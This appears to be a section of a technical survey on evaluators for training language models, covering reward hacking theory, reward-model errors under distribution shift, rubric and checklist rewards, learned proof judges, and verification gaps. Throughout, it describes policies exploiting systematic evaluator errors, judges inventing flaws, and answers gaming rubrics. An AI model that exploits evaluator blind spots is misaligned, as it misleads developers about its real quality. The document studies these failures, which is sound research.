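Wentworth returned to the dispute in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He expects that if he researched his keyboard or refrigerator in depth, he would usually find defects he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little incentive to fix defects that buyers can't see. This weakens Leike's example of the smartphone buyer, because the buyer can compare phones only on the features they know to look for.

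One commenter replied that buyers have only a small fraction of the resources needed to improve products, so they can still gain a lot by choosing among existing ones. That is a good defence of the claim that evaluating is easier than producing. It is less reassuring about training, because a policy, like a manufacturer, gains nothing from qualities its evaluator overlooks.

The comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* also include cases where the difficulty isn't computation. Formal verification tools can prove that a contractor's code meets a specification, but one comment argues that writing the specification takes at least as much work as writing the code. The same comment describes a product that works only if all 100 workers do their parts correctly. If the product fails, a worker may not know, even in hindsight, whether they did their own part correctly. An evaluator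 in that position lacks information that greater intelligence wouldn't supply.

### How the required accuracy depends on the task

Developers can usually tolerate some errors. How many depends partly on how often the policy succeeds. Let $s$ be the share of the policy's answers that are right, $t$ the share of right answers that the evaluator accepts, and $f$ its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

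$$\frac{ts}{ts + f(1-s)}$$

Suppose an evaluator accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. The table shows how the share of accepted answers that are right falls as the policy's success rate falls. It also gives the false-positive rate needed for 90% of accepted answers to be right, if the evaluator still accepts 95% of right ones.

| Policy's answers that are right | Accepted answers that are right, at a 5% false-positive rate | False-positive rate needed for 90% |
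|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 10.6% |
| 10% | 68% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 16% | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.011% |

When the policy's success rate falls by a factor of ten, the false-positive rate has to fall by about the same factor. A program that compares final answers can meet this requirement because it almost never accepts a wrong one. A language model judging essays or proofs probably needs much more skill in the subject to get from 5% to 0.11%. Confirming the lower rate also takes more labels. To be 95% sure that the rate is below 0.11%, a developer would have to see the evaluator reject about 2,800 wrong answers in a row.

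These numbers apply most directly when a developer filters answers, for example to build a dataset from the accepted ones. Reinforcement learning is more forgiving of random errors. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO with an evaluator that makes such errors at fixed rates. They found that the direction of learning depends only on $J = t - f$, a quantity known as Youden's index. In their simplest model, the share of right answers changes over time as

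$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \eta \, \frac{J}{\sigma} \, s^2 (1-s)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores and the $t$ in $ds/dt$ stands for time. If $J$ is positive, the share of right answers rises towards 100%, provided that the policy gets some right at the start. If $J$ is negative, the share falls towards zero. The evaluator with a 5% false-positive rate has a $J$ of 0.90 in every row of the table, so it would eventually teach even the policy that starts with 0.1% of its answers right.

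This is possible because the policy learns from average scores. Each kind of wrong answer passes one time in 20 and right answers pass 19 times in 20, so right answers become more common even when most accepted answers are wrong. The errors do slow learning. By the same formula, when 10% of the policy's answers are right, it learns at 78% of the speed it would with a perfect evaluator, and when 1% are right, at 38%. Rad and colleagues also tested the prediction by adding artificial errors to the scores of a small Qwen model learning to write Python. Its accuracy rose when $J$ was above zero and fell when $J$ was below zero.

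The result changes if the errors aren't random. Suppose the evaluator always accepts one kind of wrong answer, which makes up 5% of wrong answers at the start, and rejects all the others. The false-positive rate is still 5% and $J$ is still 0.90, but these wrong answers always score 1, while right answers score 0.95 on average. GRPO will first make rejected answers less common, then gradually replace right answers with the wrong ones that always pass, unless the run ends first or the penalty for moving away from the starting model prevents it. By the end, the false-positive rate could be close to 100%. Rad and colleagues note that both rates may drift in practice, in which case their formula gives only the direction of learning at each moment.

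An evaluator with a low measured error rate may therefore still be unsafe to train on. When its errors are random, a harder task mainly slows learning, but when they are systematic, the outcome depends on whether the policy can find a kind of bad answer that scores better than good ones, which is close to Wentworth's original point.

### When a proxy can't be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a developer can rule out such an outcome entirely. Let $V_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ be the average total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns under the reward the developer really wants, and $V_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ the average it earns under the proxy. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

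$$V_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < V_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad V_{\text{true}}(\pi) > V_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ would raise the score but make the real result worse. If no two policies are like this, the pair of reward functions is unhackable, and improving the score can never make the real result worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at one point. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen. Ignoring differences in value can also be harmless. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that gives one point for each never ranks a worse result above a better one. If the kitchen is instead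 worth 3 points, the same proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 points together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

These examples assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also act at random, the unhackable proxy that ignores the kitchen becomes hackable. Suppose one policy always cleans the attic and nothing else. It earns one point under both rewards. A second policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. The second policy earns only 0.9 points under the proxy but is worth 1.9 to the owner.

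Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. They assume a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. If the set of policies includes every small variation around some policy, then an unhackable proxy must either give all the policies in the set the same score or rank them in exactly the same order as the true reward. A useful unhackable proxy must therefore preserve every distinction between those policies in the true reward.

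The proof relies on a policy's average reward being a weighted sum:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how often the policy does so, with later occasions usually counting for less. If these frequencies can vary a little in every direction, two weighted sums of them will disagree about whether some changes are improvements, unless the sums rank all policies identically. This remains true if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, because their frequencies can also vary a little in every direction.

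If the developer limits training to a finite list of policies, there is always a useful proxy that is unhackable but ranks them differently from the true reward. However, that proxy may not be a simpler version of the true reward that only treats some unequal policies as equal. A language model samples each word from a probability distribution, so it is closer to the case where policies can vary slightly, though no network can represent every possible policy.

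The theorem restricts what an evaluator can leave out, but doesn't require every evaluator to be complicated. The program that checks whether a list is sorted ranks outputs exactly as the true reward does, and it is simple because the true reward is simple. For medical advice, an unhackable evaluator would have to account for everything that makes one way of advising patients better than another. This strongly supports the view that a perfectly safe evaluator is as complex as the task, at least in the length of its specification.

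But few developers need an evaluator to be perfectly safe. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts tiny disagreements, and disagreements about policies that training will never reach, as much as disastrous ones. They give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing proxy would undervalue this. They also stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked. They advise limiting the possible policies or the amount of optimisation, and testing any policy trained on a learned reward before deploying it.

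Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a definition closer to that practical concern. They consider only proxies that correlate with the true reward under a base policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. Suppose the cleaning robot's base policy cleans each of three rooms with a probability of one half, earning an average of 1.5 points at one point per room. Maximising the proxy that ignores the kitchen gives a policy worth at least 2 points, so the proxy isn't hackable under this definition, though it is under the stricter one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes this definition as less strict, and proves that the rewards produced by its own repair method aren't hackable under it. An evaluator can leave out a good deal and still meet this standard,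 but the trained policy may fall far short of the best one.

### Why a low error in training isn't enough

A developer normally tests a reward model on responses from the policy that generated its training data, but the optimised policy produces different responses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the difference in the reward model's accuracy between the two sets of responses, and lists unfamiliar styles, lengths and formats among the possible causes.

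For training with a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point, *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the shift as an exponential tilting of the starting policy. In the standard form, the best policy under the reward model $r$ is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting policy and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Each extra point of reward multiplies a response's relative probability by $e^{1/\beta}$, so a large error on a rare response can matter more than small errors on common ones.

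Suppose that ordinary responses deserve 5 points and the reward model gives them exactly 5. One in 10,000 of the starting policy's responses is bad and deserves 0, but the reward model gives it 15. The average error on the starting policy's responses is only 0.0015 points. Only about two comparisons in 10,000 would include a bad response, so a test set of 3,000 comparisons would probably contain none. Yet with $\beta = 1$, the ten-point lead of bad responses multiplies their probability relative to ordinary ones by about 22,000. Bad responses then make up 69% of the best policy's responses under this formula, and the average true quality of all responses falls from almost 5 points to 1.6.

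Training won't necessarily reach that policy, but it would have many chances to encounter the error. In a run the size of DeepSeek's, about 530 of the 5.3 million responses would be of the bad kind even if the policy never changed.

A low enough error before training does guarantee a low error afterward. If the reward model's average absolute error on the starting policy is $\varepsilon$, and training multiplies the probability of any response by at most $c$, then the average on the new policy can't exceed $c\varepsilon$. In the example, $c$ is about 6,900 and the limit is 10.3 points, and the actual error reaches that limit. To guarantee an error below 0.1 points after the same amount of change, the developer would need a starting error about 100 times smaller. A stronger penalty would reduce $c$ but also limit how much the policy can improve.

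This guarantee doesn't depend on how complicated the reward model is. It only requires the reward model to be accurate enough for the amount of change that training will cause, including on responses too rare to appear in a normal test. Human labels are hardest to collect for those responses.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that fitting a reward model to the starting policy's responses gives an inconsistent estimate of the best reward model for the updated policy, meaning that the estimate doesn't approach the right value even with unlimited data from the same source. The estimated direction in which to update the policy is then inconsistent too. For example, a reward model that is too simple to score every response correctly has to be more accurate on some than on others, and the training data favour those that the starting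 policy writes often.

The paper's remedy is to retrain the reward model as the policy changes, giving more weight to old responses that the new policy is more likely to write. Retraining once every few updates was enough to beat standard methods on summarisation and chat. The method reuses the existing comparisons, so it needs more computation but no new labels. However, reweighting gives the reward model no information about kinds of response that are missing from the old data.

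*The Verification Horizon* goes further and argues that, for AI systems that write software, checking a solution is now harder than generating one. The Qwen team gives two reasons. People often can't say everything they want until they see a program that gets it wrong, and training widens the gap between what they want and what the evaluator measures. The paper concludes that no fixed reward function can stay effective as a policy improves, so developers have to keep improving the evaluator too.

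The Qwen team wants an evaluator to be usable at scale, faithful to what the user wants and robust against a policy that is optimising against it. It argues that most existing methods achieve only two of these. Software tests run at scale and are fairly robust, but they cover only part of what users want. Language-model judges also run at scale and can cover more, but a stronger policy can exploit their mistakes. Human experts are faithful and robust, but there aren't enough of them to score millions of responses.

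The team also reports that better evaluators improved its own coding models, so it isn't claiming that an imperfect evaluator is useless. Its argument is mainly about how much work evaluators take over time. Each version of the evaluator may be much simpler than the policy it trains, but if every improvement in the policy requires a new version, the total work of building evaluators could still approach the work of building the system.

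## The case that rubrics and reference answers can carry the difficulty

An evaluator can also be simple if it has information that the policy lacks, like the stored answers in DeepSeek's mathematics evaluator. Supporters of rubrics extend this approach to questions with no single right answer. An expert or a stronger model works out in advance what a good response to each prompt should contain, and a less capable judge then checks responses against these criteria, which the policy doesn't see.

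The difficult work then happens once per prompt, outside the training loop. If the policy writes 16 responses to each prompt on each of five passes through the prompts, the judge uses each rubric 80 times. The developer hopes the policy will learn a skill that carries over to prompts that have no rubric.

### From criteria to a reward

Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, which is positive for something a response should do and negative for a fault. Let $g_k$ be 1 if the judge decides that the criterion holds for the response, and 0 if it doesn't. Mahmoud and colleagues calculate the reward as

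$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The numerator adds the weights of the positive criteria the response meets and the absolute weights of the faults it avoids. Dividing by the total absolute weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

For the patient who asks whether ibuprofen is safe with an ACE inhibitor, a rubric might give +5 for warning of kidney damage, +3 for asking about kidney disease and other medicines, and −2 for telling the patient to stop the prescribed drug, with a response earning those 2 points if it avoids the error. A response that gives the warning and leaves the prescription alone but asks nothing scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10, or 0.7. One that gives the warning and asks the questions but tells the patient to stop the drug scores (5 + 3 + 0)/10, or 0.8.

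GRPO would therefore favour the response with the dangerous advice, even though the judge applied every criterion correctly. Changing the fault's weight to −4 reverses the order, to 0.75 against 0.67. Whoever writes the rubric has to weigh each fault against everything a response might do well, and that takes medical judgement too.

HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, divides by the total positive weight only, according to *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*. The choice of denominator makes no difference in basic GRPO, because all responses to one prompt share it. GRPO does benefit from the many values a rubric score can take. The three criteria above can produce seven different scores, so a group of responses can be informative even if none is fully right.

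### Rubrics in medicine and science

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI tested this method on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science rubrics, both from reference answers. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria per prompt.

One of their prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, over the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents, explains that correcting too fast is risky, and recommends starting with about 150. One essential rubric criterion requires the response to recommend about 150. A judge can check this by finding the number, without knowing any physiology. But if the reference answer were wrong, the judge would mark down a correct response.

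Gunjal and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They compared rubrics with two simpler methods in which the judge gave each response a single score from 1 to 10, either with or without a reference answer. The best rubric method outperformed scoring without a reference answer by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. These are relative gains, so a rise from 20% to 26% would count as 30%. The advantage over scoring with a reference answer was small but consistent.

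In the best method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10, instead of using a weighted sum. Rubrics written for each prompt did better than a fixed list of four general criteria, such as being concise and free of factual errors. This suggests that the benefit comes mainly from criteria specific to the question, and much less from how the score is calculated.

Another experiment separates the contributions of the rubric and the reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, for which physicians had already written criteria, and tested them on 1,000 others.

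| What the judge had during training | Policy's score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| The prompt only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers worked about as well as the ones the physicians wrote. The 1.1-point difference probably means little, since another experiment in the paper gave 37.2% for rubrics that o3-mini also wrote from references. A developer with good reference answers may therefore not need experts to write the rubrics.

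The result for rubrics written without reference answers supports the position less clearly. Those rubrics contained no expert knowledge beyond what the model that wrote them already had, yet they raised the score by 8 points compared with a judge given only the prompt. Even rubrics written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the same size as the policy, led to a score of 31.9%. Part of the benefit must come from deciding what to look for before grading, whoever does it.

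Rubrics also made it possible to use a smaller judge. On the main medical data, a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter judge scored 22.0% without a rubric and 26.7% with one, compared with 25.3% when GPT-4o-mini was the judge and had no rubric. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the rubric added only 0.1 points. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench responses in the main comparison, so some of the 31% could reflect grading mistakes that the policy learned to exploit. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but doesn't have this weakness, because that test has fixed right answers.

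### Checklists for everyday instructions

Unlike medical questions, most requests to a chatbot have no reference answer. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a model write the criteria from the instruction, with no human annotation. They took 130,000 instructions from real conversations and had small models answer them, some well and some badly. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which has 72 billion parameters, then listed the ways a response could fail and turned them into weighted yes-or-no questions.

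The same 72-billion-parameter model judged the responses. It scored each one from 0 to 100 on every question 25 times, and the researchers averaged the scores. Where a program could check a requirement exactly, such as whether a sentence contains the word "dense", the model also wrote one. The researchers kept the 40% of response pairs that differed most on some criterion and used them to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO.

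The comparison below includes the same judge without a checklist, and Skywork, a 27-billion-parameter reward model that at the time ranked fourth on a leading reward-model benchmark. The first three tests measure how well a model follows explicit requirements, and the last two compare its general responses with GPT-4's.

| Test | Before training | Judge without checklist | Skywork | Judge with checklist |
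|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 75.2 | 76.0 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench | 71.4 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 51.0 | 55.1 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 28.8 | 44.8 | 36.2 |

The title overstates the result, since Skywork produced a much better policy than checklists did on AlpacaEval and a slightly better one on Arena-Hard. Checklists were, however, the only method that improved the policy on all five tests. The comparison with the unaided judge is more informative about evaluators, because both columns use the same large model. Without a checklist, that model's scores made the policy slightly worse on every test.

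In one example, a judge without a checklist graded two responses to a request to translate a greeting into Spanish. It gave 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of several languages. With a checklist that asked whether the text was an accurate and complete translation, it gave the correct translation 95 and the jumble 0. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that a judge without criteria has to decide both what matters and whether a response achieves it, and that this extra work narrows the generation-verification gap that makes training possible.

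The checklists saved human labour but used a lot of computation. Grading took about 92 hours on eight H100 processors, while training the policy on the results took about three hours. Averaging five scores instead of 25 cut the grading time to 40 hours and kept much of the benefit. The judge was also ten times the size of the policy, so the experiment doesn't show that a small evaluator with a checklist can be used to train a large model.

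Viswanathan and colleagues also had to correct the criteria. In early runs, policies sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself, so the researchers added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly, without unnecessary information.

### What expert criteria cost

HealthBench is the largest measured case of experts writing criteria for medical conversations. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries helped develop its 5,000 conversations. They wrote about 48,000 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. According to National Law Review's *HealthBench*, the physicians came from 26 specialties and helped check the grading model against human judgement.

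Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) report the cost of similar work in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*. Twenty clinicians wrote rubrics for grading the notes that an AI system makes from recordings of medical appointments. Several of the researchers work for Canvas Medical, which developed the system. A clinician's rubric took about 18 minutes to write and cost about $29.50, while one from OpenAI's o3 model cost about two cents.

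At the clinicians' price, rubrics for 5,000 conversations would cost about $150,000. HealthBench's rubrics probably cost more because they have about twice as many criteria. At the same price, rubrics for the 12,519 medical prompts that Mahmoud and colleagues used would cost about $370,000, somewhat less than the $500,000 Lambert gives for a typical contract for human comparisons. Expert rubrics are therefore expensive, but a large developer could afford them.

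Writing criteria that a judge can apply proved difficult. Shah and colleagues had each clinician pick the best and worst of several notes, then scored both notes three times with that clinician's rubric. A rubric passed only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest. Of the clinicians' 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed. The researchers selected 1,646 of these, which the judge could then apply to new versions of the system without further review by a clinician.

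The cheap rubrics, which o3 wrote, compared fairly well with clinicians' rubrics. Shah and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are opposite. In the first four experiments, two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other more than with o3's. In later ones, tau was 0.42 to 0.46 between o3's rubrics and clinicians', and 0.38 to 0.43 between clinicians'. By then most notes scored near the maximum, which left little to rank, and the researchers say this explains part of the change. A tau of 0.4 means that two rubrics order about 70% of pairs the same way if there are no ties, so even experts' rubrics often differ on which note is better.

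Grading notes is also a favourable case for a model, because the transcript of the appointment already contains most of what a good note should say and so works like a reference answer. Writing criteria for medical advice, by contrast, requires the model to know the right advice.

Some researchers think that short rubrics leave too much out. The physicians who helped build *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, found that most cases needed 28 to 32 criteria for adequate coverage, about four times the average in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Experts can at least agree on whether individual criteria are sound. For *PRBench* (2025), specialists in finance and law wrote criteria weighted from −10 to 10, and independent experts agreed with 93.9% of them. That agreement doesn't show whether the rubrics include enough criteria.

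### Training a judge with reference solutions

A reference answer can also help build a judge that later works without one. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, observe that a model that can't find the flaw in a wrong solution can often find it when shown a correct one. Finding the flaw unaided may require solving the problem, but a model that has the correct solution only needs to find where the two solutions differ and decide whether the difference is an error.

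Their method uses one model in two roles. The teacher sees the problem $x$, an attempted solution $y$ and the reference solution $y^*$, and the student sees only the problem and the attempt. The student writes a review, and training makes the probabilities it gives to each next word more like the teacher's. It does this by reducing

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; D\big(V_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x, y)\,\big\|\,V_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y, y^*)\big)$$

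where $V$ is the probability distribution over possible reviews and $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are. A second part of the training rewards the student for correctly deciding whether the attempt's final answer is right. Training the student simply to copy reviews that the teacher had written didn't help. Wu and Raghunathan think this is because the student later has to continue from its own words, which may differ from anything the teacher wrote.

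In the test, a generator attempted a problem, the judge criticised the attempt, and the generator revised it, for up to 20 rounds. Both were Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters. On mathematics problems that the generator had solved in fewer than a fifth of its first attempts, the success rate was 27.4% with the trained judge and 20.6% with an untrained one. A judge with 4 billion parameters did almost as well after training, at 26.4%. On the science problems that the generator found hardest, the success rate was 21.0% with a trained judge and 2.1% with an untrained one. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters solved 8.0% of them without a judge.

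These results are good evidence that reference solutions can give a small judge new skills. They are weaker evidence that such a judge can provide the reward, because when Wu and Raghunathan went on to train the generator inside the loop, the reward still came from comparing the generator's final answer with the stored one, and the judge only gave advice.

That training raised the generator's first-attempt success rate from 36.7% to 47.7%, though ordinary training had stopped improving it. But most of this gain didn't depend on the reference solutions. On the hard and hardest problems combined, first-attempt success rose from 23.7% to 31.2% with the trained judge, and to 29.8% when the generator criticised its own work. The gap was larger after 20 rounds of revision, when success reached 43.3% with the trained judge and 39.4% with self-criticism.

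### Checking the judge's criticisms

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used a judge's scores as the reward for training a model to write mathematical proofs in ordinary prose. A correct final answer doesn't show that a proof is sound, and many problems have no final answer. They used one general rubric instead of a reference solution for each problem, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of proofs with it. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0.

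They then trained a language model as a judge. It had to list the flaws in a proof and predict the expert's score, and its reward was 1 minus the size of its error. This left a loophole, because a judge could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the judge's reviews, and used the ratings to train a second model that checks whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. The judge's reward became the product of the two:

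$$R_{\text{judge}} = (1 - |s' - s|) \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

Here $s$ is the expert's score, $s'$ is the judge's prediction and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the second model's rating of the review. There is also a check on the review's format. A judge that predicts the right score for invented reasons now gets little reward. The average rating of the judge's reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. But the second model gave these ratings and the judge was trained to raise them, so the reviews may have improved less than the ratings suggest.

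The second model's job relies on Christiano's point that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out. To reduce the need for experts as the proofs improved, Shao and colleagues also had the judge review each proof many times and the second model check every reported flaw. A proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed reviews supported, or full marks if no review found a real flaw. This procedure replaced human scoring entirely in the last two rounds of training, and they report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements. Repeated reviews still don't help with flaws that the judge can't recognise.

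The resulting model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the learned judge's scores. They show that a learned judge can be reliable enough to train a very strong model, at least in a subject where experts agree on what counts as an error.

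But the judge wasn't simpler than the policy. Shao and colleagues started each policy from the judge's weights, and in the competitions one model both wrote and checked the proofs. For the hardest problems, it began with 64 proofs and reviewed each 64 times, for a total of 4,096 reviews before the first revision. The method saved human labour, since experts scored only a sample of proofs and reviews.

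Wu and Raghunathan tried a version of this approach and found that it had little effect. This is weak evidence against the original method, because they didn't have DeepSeek's second model and used GPT-5.2 instead, with a much smaller judge. Their own approach needs a reference solution for every training problem, while DeepSeek's needs mathematicians to score proofs and reviews.

### Who supplies the answers

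Each of these methods still needs somebody to supply reference answers, criteria or expert scores. A model can write the criteria, but it may put its own mistakes into them. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to write rubrics for questions that couldn't be answered from the evidence provided. One question asked for a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, though the documents reported no prevention trials. One model's rubric gave full marks on one criterion for answering 0.0%, as if a lack of trials proved that the drug never works. Under that rubric, an answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that no figure could be derived scored 36.

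Another model wrote answers designed to exploit each rubric. On 150 such questions, unsupported answers scored at least as well as honest ones in 8% to 26% of cases, depending on which model had written the rubric. On 45 questions chosen for their difficulty, the lowest rate was 36%. On those 45, no answer exploited the rubrics based on a prepared statement of what the evidence did and didn't support. That comparison favors the prepared rubrics, because Qin and colleagues used the same statements to decide which answers were unsupported. The rates also depend heavily on the model that makes this decision. For one set of answers, changing how they checked for unsupported answers raised the rate from 33% to as high as 76%.

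The supply of reference answers also limits which skills a developer can teach this way. A developer can pay doctors to write down answers they already know, but nobody has a solution to an open problem in mathematics. That is why Shao and colleagues wanted a judge that could find flaws without a reference solution.

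## Whether current models check answers better than they produce them

Without a reference answer, a judge must rely on its own abilities, so a small judge can supervise a stronger policy only if judging an answer takes less ability than producing one. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), by Peter West and colleagues, gave early evidence against this condition. It proposed that generative models, unlike people, can produce impressive work without understanding it equally well. Experiments with text and images supported this idea, though the results varied by task.

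Later researchers tested more directly how well models check answers. They used fixed sets of answers from models that had not trained against the judge, so their results describe how reliable a judge is before training begins. Their findings seem to conflict, partly because the researchers measured two different things.

### Two measures of the gap

One measure compares how often a model judges given answers correctly with how often it answers correctly itself. The two accuracies aren't directly comparable, because guessing gets half of all right-or-wrong judgements correct but almost never solves a mathematics problem. Also, if 90% of the answers are right, a judge that accepts everything is 90% accurate. Researchers therefore often report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of right answers the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects, so a judge that accepts everything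 scores 50%.

The other measure is the gain from filtering. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, had a model answer each question 128 times and score its own answers, then kept the ones that scored well. They define the generation-verification gap as the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use a version called verifier gain, which pools the answers to all questions. If $s$ is again the share of answers that are right, $t$ the share of right answers the judge accepts and $f$ its false-positive rate, then

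$$\text{gain} = \frac{ts}{ts + f(1-s)} - s = \frac{s(1-s)(t-f)}{ts + f(1-s)}$$

The gain is positive whenever $t$ is larger than $f$. A judge can therefore be useful without being more accurate than the model it grades, as long as it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Two invented models show how far apart the measures can be:

| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 90% | 5% |
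| Right answers it accepts | 95% | 60% |
| Wrong answers it accepts | 30% | 40% |
| Balanced accuracy as a judge | 82.5% | 60% |
| Judging accuracy minus answering accuracy | −7.5 points | +55 points |
| Accepted answers that are right | 96.6% | 7.3% |
| Gain from filtering | +6.6 points | +2.3 points |

The strong model is worse at judging answers than at producing them, but discarding the answers it judges wrong still cuts its error rate from 10% to 3.4%. The weak model keeps mostly wrong answers (93%), even though it seems far better at judging than at answering.

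Pooling answers across questions can make a judge look better than it is. A judge that accepted every answer to easy questions and rejected every answer to hard ones would have a positive verifier gain without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones on any single question. It would be useless for GRPO, which only compares answers to the same question. Lu and colleagues therefore tested their measure on 144 pairs of models, letting one model attempt each question up to ten times until the other accepted an answer. Verifier gain predicted the actual improvement well, and better with ten attempts than with three.

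Filtering also depends on what the model produces. If it gives the same wrong answer every time, even a perfect judge can't find a right one. When the answers vary, a perfect judge can help a great deal. According to *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a perfect judge choosing among all the attempts on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a test of AI agents, would find a correct solution to 98.9% of the tasks. Ordinary judges fall short partly because they often give the same score to two complex solutions of different quality.

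### Why the gain can shrink as models improve

Song and colleagues tested base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained further to follow instructions or reason. They found that the smallest models gained nothing from filtering their own answers to mathematics problems, even when they got a fair number right. For larger models, they divided the gain on each question by the room left for improvement. This relative gap grew steadily with the computation used to pre-train the model, if the model wrote out its reasoning before giving a score.

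Newer models don't continue this trend. Lu and colleagues found that Qwen3 models and the reasoning models DeepSeek released with R1 gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. Across the 21 models that had received further training, better solvers were also more accurate judges, but they didn't gain more from judging their own answers because they were more likely to accept their own wrong answers as correct.

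Lu and colleagues suggest that these newer models already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's responses and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, but only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If so, a small gain from another check doesn't show that a model is bad at checking, since it may already have corrected the mistakes it can recognise. Counting phrases is weak evidence of real checking, though, and the models gained more when a model from another family judged their answers.

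### Accepting right answers and missing wrong ones

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* compares solving and verifying on the same tasks, covering multiple-choice reasoning, program writing and multi-step problems. Across several benchmarks and model families, the models were often less accurate at verifying than at solving, which challenges the assumption that checking is easier. Such a judge can still be useful as a filter, as the example of the invented strong model shows, but a developer can't assume that a model able to do a task can also grade it.

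*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) finds that models accept right answers more reliably than they reject wrong ones. The study had 15 models answer questions and judge one another's answers. The judges usually accepted more than 70% of right answers, and close to 100% when a strong model had written them. How often they rejected wrong answers depended much more on which model had written them. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a stronger solver. This comparison used only questions that every model got wrong at least once, so the gap isn't simply a result of the stronger model failing on harder questions.

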